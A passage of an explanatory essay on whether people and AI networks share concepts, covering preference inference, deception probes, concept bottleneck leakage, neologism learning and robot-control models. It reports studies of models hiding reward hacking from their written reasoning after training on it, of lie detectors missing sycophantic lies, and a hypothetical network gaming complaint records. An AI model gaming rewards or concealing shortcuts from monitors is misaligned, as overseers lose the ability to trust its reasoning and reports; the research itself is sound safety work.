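The machine gives the bakery a probability of 0.009/0.090, or 10 per cent. If it allows a 50 per cent chance that she doesn't know, in which case she would be certain to choose the restaurant on the last two trips, the likelihoods become

- 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45,
- 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09.

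The bakery's probability rises to 83 per cent, though Alice's behaviour is the same.

This pattern appeared in simulated mazes. In the hardest case, a program that inferred only the walker's preference inferred the wrong one with high confidence, while a program that also inferred what the walker had noticed got it right. Of 100 people given the same task, 70 per cent identified the preference correctly in the hardest case, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the others. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the second program's and 0.76 with the first's, but these figures rest on only four scenarios.

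The paper also limits how much performance a machine can lose by ignoring the person's simplified view:

loss ≤ γR/(1 − γ)² × D.

R is the largest reward for one step, D measures how far the person's idea of what actions do differs from the truth, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The multiplier γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can matter a great deal in long tasks. This describes the worst case rather than the usual one. The researchers also knew in advance which concept the walker might lack and wrote it into the program. A machine in a real city would have to work out what Alice hadn't noticed, and the list of possibilities is practically endless.

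### Reasons to expect less trouble

If natural abstractions are common, a network that predicts the vault well will probably represent "diamond" in a simple way. The translator would then need little more than one direction in activation space, while the simulator would still need a model of human reasoning, so penalising complicated reporters might favour the translator after all. Christiano and colleagues report that some optimists similarly expect training on easy questions to lead to honest answers on hard ones. Others expect people to manage with weaker systems, whose tasks they can break into parts small enough to check.

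Supervisors could also ignore the system's concepts and judge it by outcomes. AlphaZero's designers didn't need to share its idea of king safety, since they could reward it for winning. Chess suits this approach unusually well, because games end quickly, losing does no harm and the program can't change the recorded result. The supermarket could count customers who fall ill, but that may take weeks, and more customers will have eaten the cheese by then. If the network also handles complaints, it could improve its record by making complaints harder to submit.

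More measurements would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on the sensors, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all of them. Laboratory tests are probably good enough for cheese, but outcomes are a much weaker check when the harm is slow, irreversible or easy to hide.

### Activation monitors on unfamiliar cases

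Developers now use probes to monitor language models in operation as well as to study them. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), one advantage of probes is that they use less compute than the alternative of having a second model read the whole text, because they reuse activations the model has already computed.

Researchers usually score these monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Scores on familiar cases are often excellent. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on a small model's lies about geography and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a template, and the probe may have learned to detect the template.

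*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested more varied lies in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of lie they were trained on. Those trained on any of five basic types also worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on one unusual type of lie scored about 0.28 on the five basic types, which means they usually rated honest answers as more suspicious than lies. A probe trained on all the types did well on all of them.

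That last result suggests that many of the failures came from the probes' training examples, not from a lack of information in the network. The supermarket's probe would likewise learn to use h₂ if the manager added some contaminated cheese to its training set. The network may still lack a single concept of lying, because a probe can combine separate concepts itself. A supermarket probe with weights (1, 1) would catch both warm and contaminated food, even if the network never grouped them.

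Comparing versions of the model gives better evidence of a mismatch. Probes transferred much better between sycophantic lies and the basic types before the extra training that turned the model into a chat assistant. That training seems to have separated kinds of lies that people group together, so a supervisor's concept can stop fitting a model after an update.

The choice of examples matters in other studies too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes and attributed their differences mainly to training data. A probe trained on bare factual statements could do poorly on conversations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single improved probe for deception raised the score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception with hindsight raised it by 0.108. The paper recommends that organisations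 decide which kinds of deception worry them and train a probe for each. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with kinds of deception that nobody has thought of.

Some results are more encouraging. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that a few examples of spam can be enough to train a reliable probe if there are plenty of ordinary messages, though spam is a simple and familiar concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by only a few hundredths for probes for harmful text, but by up to 0.21 for probes for another concept. A monitor for robots in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) averaged 0.81 on tasks outside its training set. Monitors can therefore work on unfamiliar cases, but a high score on familiar cases does not reliably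 predict when they will.

### Training on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so supervisors can watch that reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a run in which training acted directly on this reasoning. The passage concerns *reward hacking*, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

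The run was small and not part of any released model's training. Words about reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before.

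The 61 per cent figure measures vocabulary, and disclosure probably fell by less. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 89 of these would have appeared in the reasoning at first and 80 later, while the number omitted would have risen from 11 to 46.

This is evidence of a bad incentive rather than mismatched concepts. At the start, the model's reasoning mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts in terms people recognised, so the model probably distinguished them much as its supervisors did. Training then made the model less likely to write about them. The comparison run suggests that developers can avoid this by not training on the reasoning directly. That wouldn't help the supermarket manager, because the network's reasoning could state openly that the cheese had stayed cold and was therefore safe.

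## Can people and networks be brought to share concepts?

The supermarket network groups food by whether it stayed cold, but the manager wants it grouped by whether it will make somebody ill, so the network sells contaminated cheese that stayed cold. People have tried to fix such mismatches both by training networks to use human categories and by finding words for the networks' categories and teaching them to people.

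### Making a network answer through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores a list of named concepts, then has to work out its answer from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays and another that identifies birds. In the X-ray model, one part of the network, g, turns an image x into concept scores ĉ = g(x), for signs such as bone spurs or a narrow gap between the bones. Another part, f, turns the scores into a grade, ŷ = f(ĉ). Training can adjust both parts together to reduce

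L = L_task(ŷ, y) + λ L_concept(ĉ, c),

where y is the correct grade and c holds radiologists' labels for the concepts. L_task penalises wrong grades, L_concept penalises wrong concept scores, and λ sets how much the concept scores count. Designers can also train f separately, on the radiologists' labels instead of g's scores.

A supervisor can correct a concept's score and let the model recompute its answer. Suppose the model scores bone spurs at 0.9 and narrowing at 0.2, and computes the grade as 2 × spurs + narrowing, which gives 2.0. If a radiologist recognises that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0, the grade drops to 0.2.

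On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The typical error was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for a standard network, and correcting two of the ten concepts reduced it to about 0.3. The bird model used 112 concepts, such as beak shape and wing colour, to choose among 200 species. It misidentified 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 17.5 per cent for a standard network. But it got only about 3 per cent of the concepts wrong, while linear probes trained on the standard network got 9 per cent wrong.

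The bottleneck also made the bird model less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 63 per cent of the birds and the bottleneck model 48 per cent. Many species share a beak shape, so each shape appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the model was less likely to learn to associate a shape with a background.

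These corrections came from the datasets' own labels, as if the supervisor were always right. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tried less reliable sources on an artificial benchmark, where a bottleneck model began with 84.5 per cent accuracy. Correcting at most one uncertain concept per case raised accuracy to 91.8 per cent when the corrections were perfect and to 88.6 per cent when an expert made them. When the expert corrected every uncertain concept, accuracy fell to 86.0 per cent, and corrections from a language model left it slightly lower than with no corrections.

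### How fractional scores carry extra information

Concept scores are usually fractions, and a fraction has room for more than a yes or a no. Researchers call the extra information *leakage*. Suppose the supermarket trains a bottleneck model to forecast refunds, with "kept cold" as its only named concept. Customers want refunds for food that got warm and for food that was contaminated, but nobody has supplied "contaminated" as a concept. The model could learn these scores:

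| Product | Did it stay cold? | Score for "kept cold" | Refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cheese | Yes | 0.9 | No |
| Contaminated cheese | Yes | 0.7 | Yes |
| Cheese left out overnight | No | 0.1 | Yes |

If f forecasts a refund whenever the score is below 0.8, every forecast is right. The manager reads any score above 0.5 as a yes, so the concept seems right too. The manager then checks the temperature log, finds that the contaminated cheese did stay cold, and raises its score from 0.7 to 1. The correction is accurate, but it changes the forecast from "refund", which was right, to "no refund".

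Training favours this arrangement. Suppose one cold product in ten is contaminated, and the loss is −log of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Scoring the contaminated products at 0.7 instead of 0.9 raises the average concept loss for cold products from 0.105 to 0.130. Without the leak, f can't distinguish contaminated cold products from the others and does best by giving each cold product a 10 per cent chance of a refund, for an average task loss of 0.325. With the leak, the task loss can fall almost to zero, so the leak lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 13.

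Leakage can occur even without this incentive. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a collection with no fours or fives, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no". A second network then used the scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69 per cent of the time, whereas the labels alone would allow only 50 per cent. The scores also reflect how much a digit looks like a 4 or a 5, which helps identify the digit.

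In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had labels for only two. A network given the true labels of those two could reach an AUROC of at most 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 by passing on the missing concept through its scores for the other two.

Rounding the scores to yes or no removes much of the leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as exactly what rounding would remove:

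leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, c holds the rounded scores and ĉ the fractional ones. For the cold products above, this is 0.325 − 0 = 0.325. But rounding isn't a complete cure, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that several yes-or-no concepts can jointly encode more than their names suggest.

Checking the accuracy of the concepts won't expose a leak, since the refund model labels every product correctly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test much like Hewitt and Liang's random tags for probes. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so that they carry no information about the right answer, and retrains the model. A model that bases its decisions on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. The paper's own model passed, while an existing one that works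 without human concept labels leaked strongly.

### Side channels

An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse, and most real lists are incomplete. Many designers therefore add a *side channel*, a set of unnamed activations that f receives alongside the concept scores. Koh and colleagues noted that the side channel may carry the same concept that the supervisor is trying to correct, so changing the named score might not have the intended effect.

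*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that side channels can be harmless if training prepares the model for corrections. The method adds a loss term that measures the model's error when every concept score is set to its true value. On the bird photographs, with only 22 concepts, a model trained this way with 500 unnamed activations identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for a strict bottleneck. It also used the named concepts in much the same way as the strict bottleneck. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five activations that counted most towards a species, compared with 2.0 without the extra term.

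Real supervisors, however, will correct only a few concepts. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) corrected 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, in bird models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's term. Correcting all 50 helped slightly, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the model's average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty during training for each correction that increased the error reduced this to 51.4 per cent, and accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. The increases were small, but they are averages over many photographs, so correcting a concept to its true value could still make the error much worse on a single photograph.

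Supervisors can at least measure how much a model depends on its side channel. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) replace the side channel with a value that doesn't depend on the input and count how often the answer stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, sometimes even when the named concepts were enough for the task. Training can penalise this reliance. In a model that classifies faces as young or not, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 per cent, and the largest weights moved from unnamed activations to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy falls further when the named concepts leave out more of what the task needs.

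The same comparison could help with individual cases. If switching off the side channel changes the forecast for a cheese from "refund" to "no refund", the named concepts don't explain the original forecast, and the manager has a reason to send the cheese to a laboratory.

### Fixing a few concepts in place

Bottleneck models usually need concept labels for all their training examples. *Concept anchoring* needs far fewer, because it gives only one or two concepts a fixed place in the network and lets the others settle where they like. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this on very small networks that squeeze a colour into four or five numbers and then rebuild it. They labelled about 83 of 96,064 training examples as red. For those examples, they added the penalty

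1 − ẑ · v,

where ẑ holds the activations, scaled to length 1, and v = (1, 0, 0, 0) is a direction they had chosen in advance. The penalty is zero when the activations point exactly along v. Another term kept the colours from bunching together.

Once the network was trained, the researchers knew where to find red without training a probe. When they subtracted the red component from the activations, the error in rebuilding pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, about what they would expect if the network produced grey instead. Lime and purple didn't change. Permanently deleting the weights for the red axis removed red but also ruined cyan, which the network had partly stored on it. A version of the network with extra penalties to keep other colours off the axis lost only red.

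Colour is an easy case. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering*, an earlier account of the work, warns that colours have an unusually simple geometry and that people would find deception much harder to label than red. It also notes that no one knows how much the method would reduce a large network's performance. A large network might also keep a second copy of an anchored concept elsewhere, a risk that Barez and colleagues raise about concept directions in general.

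### Noticing that a concept is missing

Somebody would have to think of contamination before they could anchor "contaminated". In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to notice that a list of concepts is missing one. They imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks. When the traveller dives into the ocean, both shrink together, and the traveller can't explain why without a concept of depth.

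The method looks for a similar pattern in a network. It takes the directions of two supplied concepts, q₁ and q₂, and an unnamed feature d from a sparse autoencoder. It then measures how similar each pair is on a scale from −1 to 1, counting only differences that affect the network's answer. If d resembles both concepts, or opposes both, one would expect the concepts to resemble each other. The three are *frustrated* if

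sign(s(q₁, q₂)) ≠ sign(s(q₁, d) × s(q₂, d)).

Suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.4, and a feature for depth has similarities of −0.5 and −0.6 to them. The product of the depth feature's two similarities is +0.3, but the distances' similarity to each other is negative, so the test flags the pair with a score of 0.3.

Parisini and colleagues tried this on a model that detects sarcasm in news headlines. The model had the concepts "positive sentiment" and "negative sentiment", but not the strength of the sentiment, which tends to rise with both. Adding strength as a third concept lowered the frustration between the first two. Adding a wing pattern as a concept to a model that tells gulls from terns had the same effect. An ordinary measure of similarity, which ignores how the concepts affect the model's answer, showed no difference in either case.

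The evidence is thin so far. Both results only just reach statistical significance (p = 0.0488), and the researchers knew in advance which concept was missing. Three quantities can also be related in this way when no concept is missing, so a high score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is a gap. The test identifies the unnamed feature that causes the conflict, but someone still has to work out what it means.

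A network can be designed to find its own concepts, which people then have to name and learn. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, built an image classifier that finds concepts this way and bases its answers on them. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. In a study that asked 72 participants to name groups of pictures and spot the odd one out, people found its concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

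### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues, who proposed writing the network's version of "sentiment" with a subscript M, think people will need many new words to understand AI systems. A useful word leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations but is specific enough to be informative. "Doomscrolling" meets both conditions, while a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific to use often.

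One objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the gap between human and model concepts seemed to narrow while models were catching up with people, but they expect it to widen once models can do things nobody knows how to do. The evidence doesn't clearly support either view, since larger language models matched people's similarity judgments about as well as smaller ones did.

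Others object that existing words are enough, because a long description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible, but point out that life would be awkward without the word "house", because people would have to describe one every time and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument about convenience, but a clumsy description that specifies exactly which cheese the network will sell is more useful to a supervisor than a short word that nobody can define.

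Hewitt and colleagues think a complete map of the network's features wouldn't replace such words either. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still don't understand the worm well. Hewitt and colleagues add that the learner has to be able to grasp a new word, which is why they approve of teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

### Training a single word

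*Neologism learning* adds a word to a language model without changing anything else. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. A language model begins by converting each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The researchers added one new embedding, e, froze the rest of the model and adjusted e to minimise

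the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where x is a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the blank, y⁺ is a reply that shows the intended concept, and y⁻ is an ordinary reply. The loss L falls as y⁺ becomes more likely, both in absolute terms and compared with y⁻. When the new word isn't in the prompt, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

The researchers trained seven words, with 2,100 examples for each. They measured how far each word moved Gemma from its ordinary behaviour towards that of the training replies:

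share of gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) ÷ (score of training replies − ordinary score).

Gemma's ordinary replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training replies for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's replies averaged about two sentences, which closed 98 per cent of that gap.

They also asked Gemma what each new word meant. To check its answers, they replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's descriptions and synonyms and measured the effect in the same way. They call this test *plug-in evaluation*.

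| Intended concept | New word | Gemma's description | Gemma's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reply | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short reply | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A figure above 100 per cent means that the effect was stronger than in the training replies. Without "single sentence", the synonyms' average would fall to 15 per cent. The success of Gemma's longer descriptions is surprising, because the model had never been given a description of any of these words.

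But plug-in evaluation tests whether a description works on the model, not whether it informs a person. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as producing incomplete or incoherent replies, "like a digital shrug", and this description had the strongest effect in the table. Yet somebody reading it would expect broken sentences and might not be on guard against a fluent but false answer.

### "Give me a lack answer"

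The researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence replies. One was "lack", which seemed to have little to do with brevity. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's replies fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, it listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The phrase also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much stronger model that had never been given the new word, where the median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4.

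Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that affects models the way another word does, although people see no connection between the two. The name may be a little strong, because a person who received such an odd request might also guess that the answer should lack something. Putting random nouns in the same place would show how much of the effect comes from "lack" itself and how much from the strange phrasing. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so similar training may explain why they share the association.

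Even so, the finding matters for supervision. A supervisor who reads "lack" in one model's instruction to another would probably not realise that the word is a request for a shorter reply. A shorter reply is harmless, but another word could have a hidden effect on something more important.

Most of the concepts in these experiments were human ones chosen by the researchers, who already knew what each new word was supposed to mean. These included five more complicated concepts, such as words to do with islands. For four of the five, the new word worked about as well as spelling out the concept in the prompt. The exceptions include a word for replies to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability and, in the earlier paper, a word for replies that a model itself rates as good. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that people can use new words to instruct a model than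 that people can learn new concepts from those words.

### What a supervisor gets for the cost

Teaching a model a new word takes only a few thousand examples and leaves its other abilities unchanged, and the word lets a supervisor give more precise instructions. But the word has an effect only when it appears in the prompt. It doesn't show whether the model uses the concept the rest of the time, and it can't prevent the model from basing its output on something else.

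A bottleneck gives more control, since the supervisor can see the named scores for every case and change them. Some driving systems have named intermediate outputs for similar reasons. But a bottleneck requires labelling and sometimes reduces accuracy. The loss ranged from nothing on the X-rays to more than 25 percentage points on the birds with only 22 concepts. A side channel recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the supervisor then sees only part of what the answer depends on.

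The supervisor also has to understand the supplied concepts. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Labels from a standard dataset can also use a familiar word in a sense that the user doesn't share. Designers would need to check the names with the people who will supervise the system.

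The supermarket manager would still have to suspect contamination before using most of these methods. A bottleneck requires labels for contamination, and anchoring or a new word requires examples of it. A high frustration score, or a forecast that changes when the side channel is turned off, could raise that suspicion. But researchers have tested frustration scores only where they already knew what was missing.

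## What do robot-control networks represent?

Robot-control networks output movements rather than words or scores, and very different representations can produce the same movements. When asked to pick up a cup, one robot may have something like the concept of a cup and look for one, while another may reach for the place where the cup always stood during training. An observer cannot tell them apart until the cup is somewhere else.

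### From an instruction to a movement

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Its designers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text, and train it on recordings of people operating robots. They usually then *fine-tune* it, training it a little more on demonstrations of the tasks it will perform.

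*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs for robot-control networks. OpenVLA uses the first, in which the network produces movements one symbol at a time, as a language model produces words. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 uses the second, in which a smaller network called the *action expert* takes the activations of the vision-language part as input and computes the movements.

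π0.5 plans 50 movements at a time. Each movement is a list of seven numbers: three for shifting the gripper, three for turning it and one for opening or closing it. The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten steps, a method called *flow matching*. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, give the training rule. For a random start x₀ and a demonstrated movement x₁, the network sees a point somewhere between the two and learns to predict

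v = x₁ − x₀.

Suppose the person in the recording moved the gripper 4 centimetres and the random start is 1. Then v is 3, and ten steps of 0.3 bring the value from 1 to 4. When the robot is working, x₁ is not available, so the action expert has to estimate v from the images and the instruction.

### Replaying one task during another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested whether robot-control models represent tasks or only paths. They recorded a model's activations while it performed task A. Then they gave it task B, with a different scene and instruction, and replaced its activations with the recorded ones at every time step. They reasoned that a model that represented a task such as "pick up the cup" would find the object in the new scene, while a model that had stored a path would repeat task A's movements.

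Researchers overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot followed task A's movements even though its cameras showed task B's scene. It completed task B in 2.6 per cent of episodes.

To score an episode, the researchers compared the direction of each movement with the movements the robot normally makes in task A and in task B. They left out steps where the two similarities differed by no more than 0.05. This choice makes little difference for π0.5 but a large one for some of the other models:

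| Model | Closer to task A, near-ties left out | Closer to task A, near-ties included | Task B completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

The 6.7 per cent for GR00T also comes from a different measure, the velocity of the gripper. The two weakest results in the first column are averages over very different cases. SmolVLA followed task A in 78.6 per cent of episodes when the researchers overwrote its action expert, but in 25.6 per cent when they overwrote its vision-language part. GR00T's figure ranged from 33.3 to 85.6 per cent, depending on the set of tasks.

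The content of the recorded activations matters. When the researchers injected random activations of the same size into π0.5, its movements were closer to task A's in 45.5 per cent of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. But this measure is loose. When the researchers played the recorded activations back in shuffled order in three retrained versions of π0.5, 70 to 83 per cent of episodes still counted as task A. A stricter test compares the shapes of whole paths. By that measure, 87 per cent of 338 episodes were closer to task A, though only 11 of the 24 episodes with long tasks were.

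### The arm that closed on empty air

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, such as putting a soft toy in a bowl or stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they injected the block-stacking activations while asking for the toy task, the arm reached for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they injected the toy-task activations while asking for block stacking, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, it never performed the wrong task.

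Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In 50 of 50 trials the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper there and released at the recorded position. If another block was in the way, the arm picked up that block instead. They conclude that fine-tuned models learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed places in the workspace.

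The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The injection replaced the output of the action expert's last layer, and the model computes v from that output alone, so what the cameras show can no longer affect the result. Suppose that in task A the random start was 1 and the movement was 4, so that v was 3. Injecting that v with a new random start of 1 must give 4 again, while a new start of −2 gives 1, which matches neither task. In a simulation check by Grant and colleagues, reusing the original random numbers reproduced task A's movement exactly, while fresh ones gave errors two to four times the size of the movement. They therefore reused the original numbers on the real arm.

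The arm was in effect replaying its own recorded commands. A robot with a perfect concept of a cup would fail the test too, because its last layer would contain the movements it had computed for the cup's old position. The 50 trials show that the injection took control of the arm, but not what the model represents before it computes a movement.

Two further results have the same weakness. At half strength, the injection still made π0.5 follow task A in 34 of 35 episodes, but at quarter strength it did so in only 4. Simple mixing would produce roughly this result. If each layer mostly passes on what it receives, blending half of the recording into two successive layers leaves about 75 per cent of it in the output (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), and blending in a quarter leaves about 44 per cent (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25). The researchers also fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, and the injection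 worked in all 54 episodes each time. If the injection determines the output, the amount of training should make no difference.

The most informative trial on the real arm may be the one without injection. When the researchers gave π0.5 the ordinary instruction and moved the object, the arm reached it in its new place.

### A goal in the earlier layers

The vision-language part is a better place to look for a concept of the task, because the action expert still has to turn that part's contents into movements for the current scene. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words in scenes that allowed several goals. They computed one direction by comparing a real instruction with the filler, then added it to π0.5's early activations.

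| What π0.5 received | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| The real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler only | 12 of 150 |
| Filler and the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler and a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| Filler and another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

Similar edits worked on X-VLA and GR00T, and partly on SmolVLA. They did not work on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. So in most of these models, the early layers hold something that selects a goal, and the later layers turn that goal into movement.

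It is less clear what the directions represent, because the researchers computed each one in the same scene where they used it. A direction that makes the robot fetch a bowl could mean "the bowl", "the thing on the left" or "the third task from training". Moving the bowl and then adding the same direction would help distinguish these possibilities. If the robot went to the bowl's new position, the direction would be much more like a concept of a bowl than a stored location.

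### Instructions that a model contains but doesn't need

The same study compared how well the models performed with the correct instruction and with none. In one set of tasks, the objects in view largely reveal what to do, while in another, a single scene allows several goals.

| Model | Clear scene, with instruction | Clear scene, without | Several goals, with instruction | Several goals, without |
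|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |

Probes on the late layers could distinguish kinds of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy. OpenVLA-OFT therefore contained information about the instruction in the clear scenes but hardly needed it. A supervisor who found this information in the activations could wrongly conclude that the robot was following the instruction. The probes' task was also fairly easy. They only had to separate categories such as correct, empty and negated instructions, which they could do without finding a representation of what the instruction meant.

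Grant and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper, based on three models, that "vision completely dominates". The newer figures support a weaker claim. When the scene did not make the goal clear, every model in the table failed at least 88 per cent of the time without an instruction. SmolVLA needed an instruction even when the scene did make the goal clear, succeeding in 89 per cent of those episodes with the instruction and in none of 500 without it.

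However, a robot can need an instruction without understanding it. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 episodes. Demonstrations of tasks probably give a robot few examples of holding back. Changing only the name of the object in an instruction also made no significant difference to where π0.5's gripper ended up.

Wulff and Cangelosi looked at such changes in more detail in October 2026, using π0.5 and a newer GR00T, N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways:

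- replacing a word with a synonym,
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple",
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right",
- naming an object that wasn't in the scene,
- deleting the whole instruction.

They measured how much each change to the instruction affected the action expert's error in predicting the demonstrated movement, and which layers were responsible. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions, and much less to synonyms and absent objects. A supervisor would want synonyms to make little difference, but it is worrying that GR00T reacted about as little when a noun referred to nothing in the scene.

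These results fit a model that uses an instruction partly as a label for one of its trained tasks. Without the label, it can't select the right task, but one wrong noun in a familiar sentence may not matter. The strong effect of "left" and "right" suggests that the models also use some individual words. But Wulff and Cangelosi compared the output with the original demonstration, so a robot would count as having changed whether it correctly went right when told "right" or became confused. They didn't let the robots carry out the altered instructions, so the study measures whether words influence movement, not whether the robot interprets them correctly.

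Their figures are also more reliable for GR00T than for π0.5. To save computing time, they estimated most of the effects instead of measuring each with a separate intervention. When they checked some of the estimates, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimated and measured effects had opposite signs.

### Memorised scenes and general skills

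Much of this work uses models fine-tuned on LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tasks. If a cup stands in nearly the same place in every demonstration, "go to the cup" and "go to that place" produce the same movements, so training does not favor the first over the second. The husky detector relied on snow because its training photographs had the same problem.

Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, on which π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent when objects were moved. OpenVLA and an older model, π0, failed every time. These results are better evidence than the 99.6 per cent figure that the models rely on familiar positions, because nobody had altered the models' activations. They still don't show where the problem lies, since a robot could recognise the moved cup but be unable to produce the movements to reach it.

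In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation inside the networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of π0.5 and OpenVLA and sorted the features into general and memorised ones. A general feature activates briefly at similar moments in many episodes, such as each time the gripper closes on something. A memorised feature stays active through most of one episode or in one scene.

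| Model and fine-tuning data | Features examined | Memorised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, ten LIBERO tasks | 9,389 | 99.6% |
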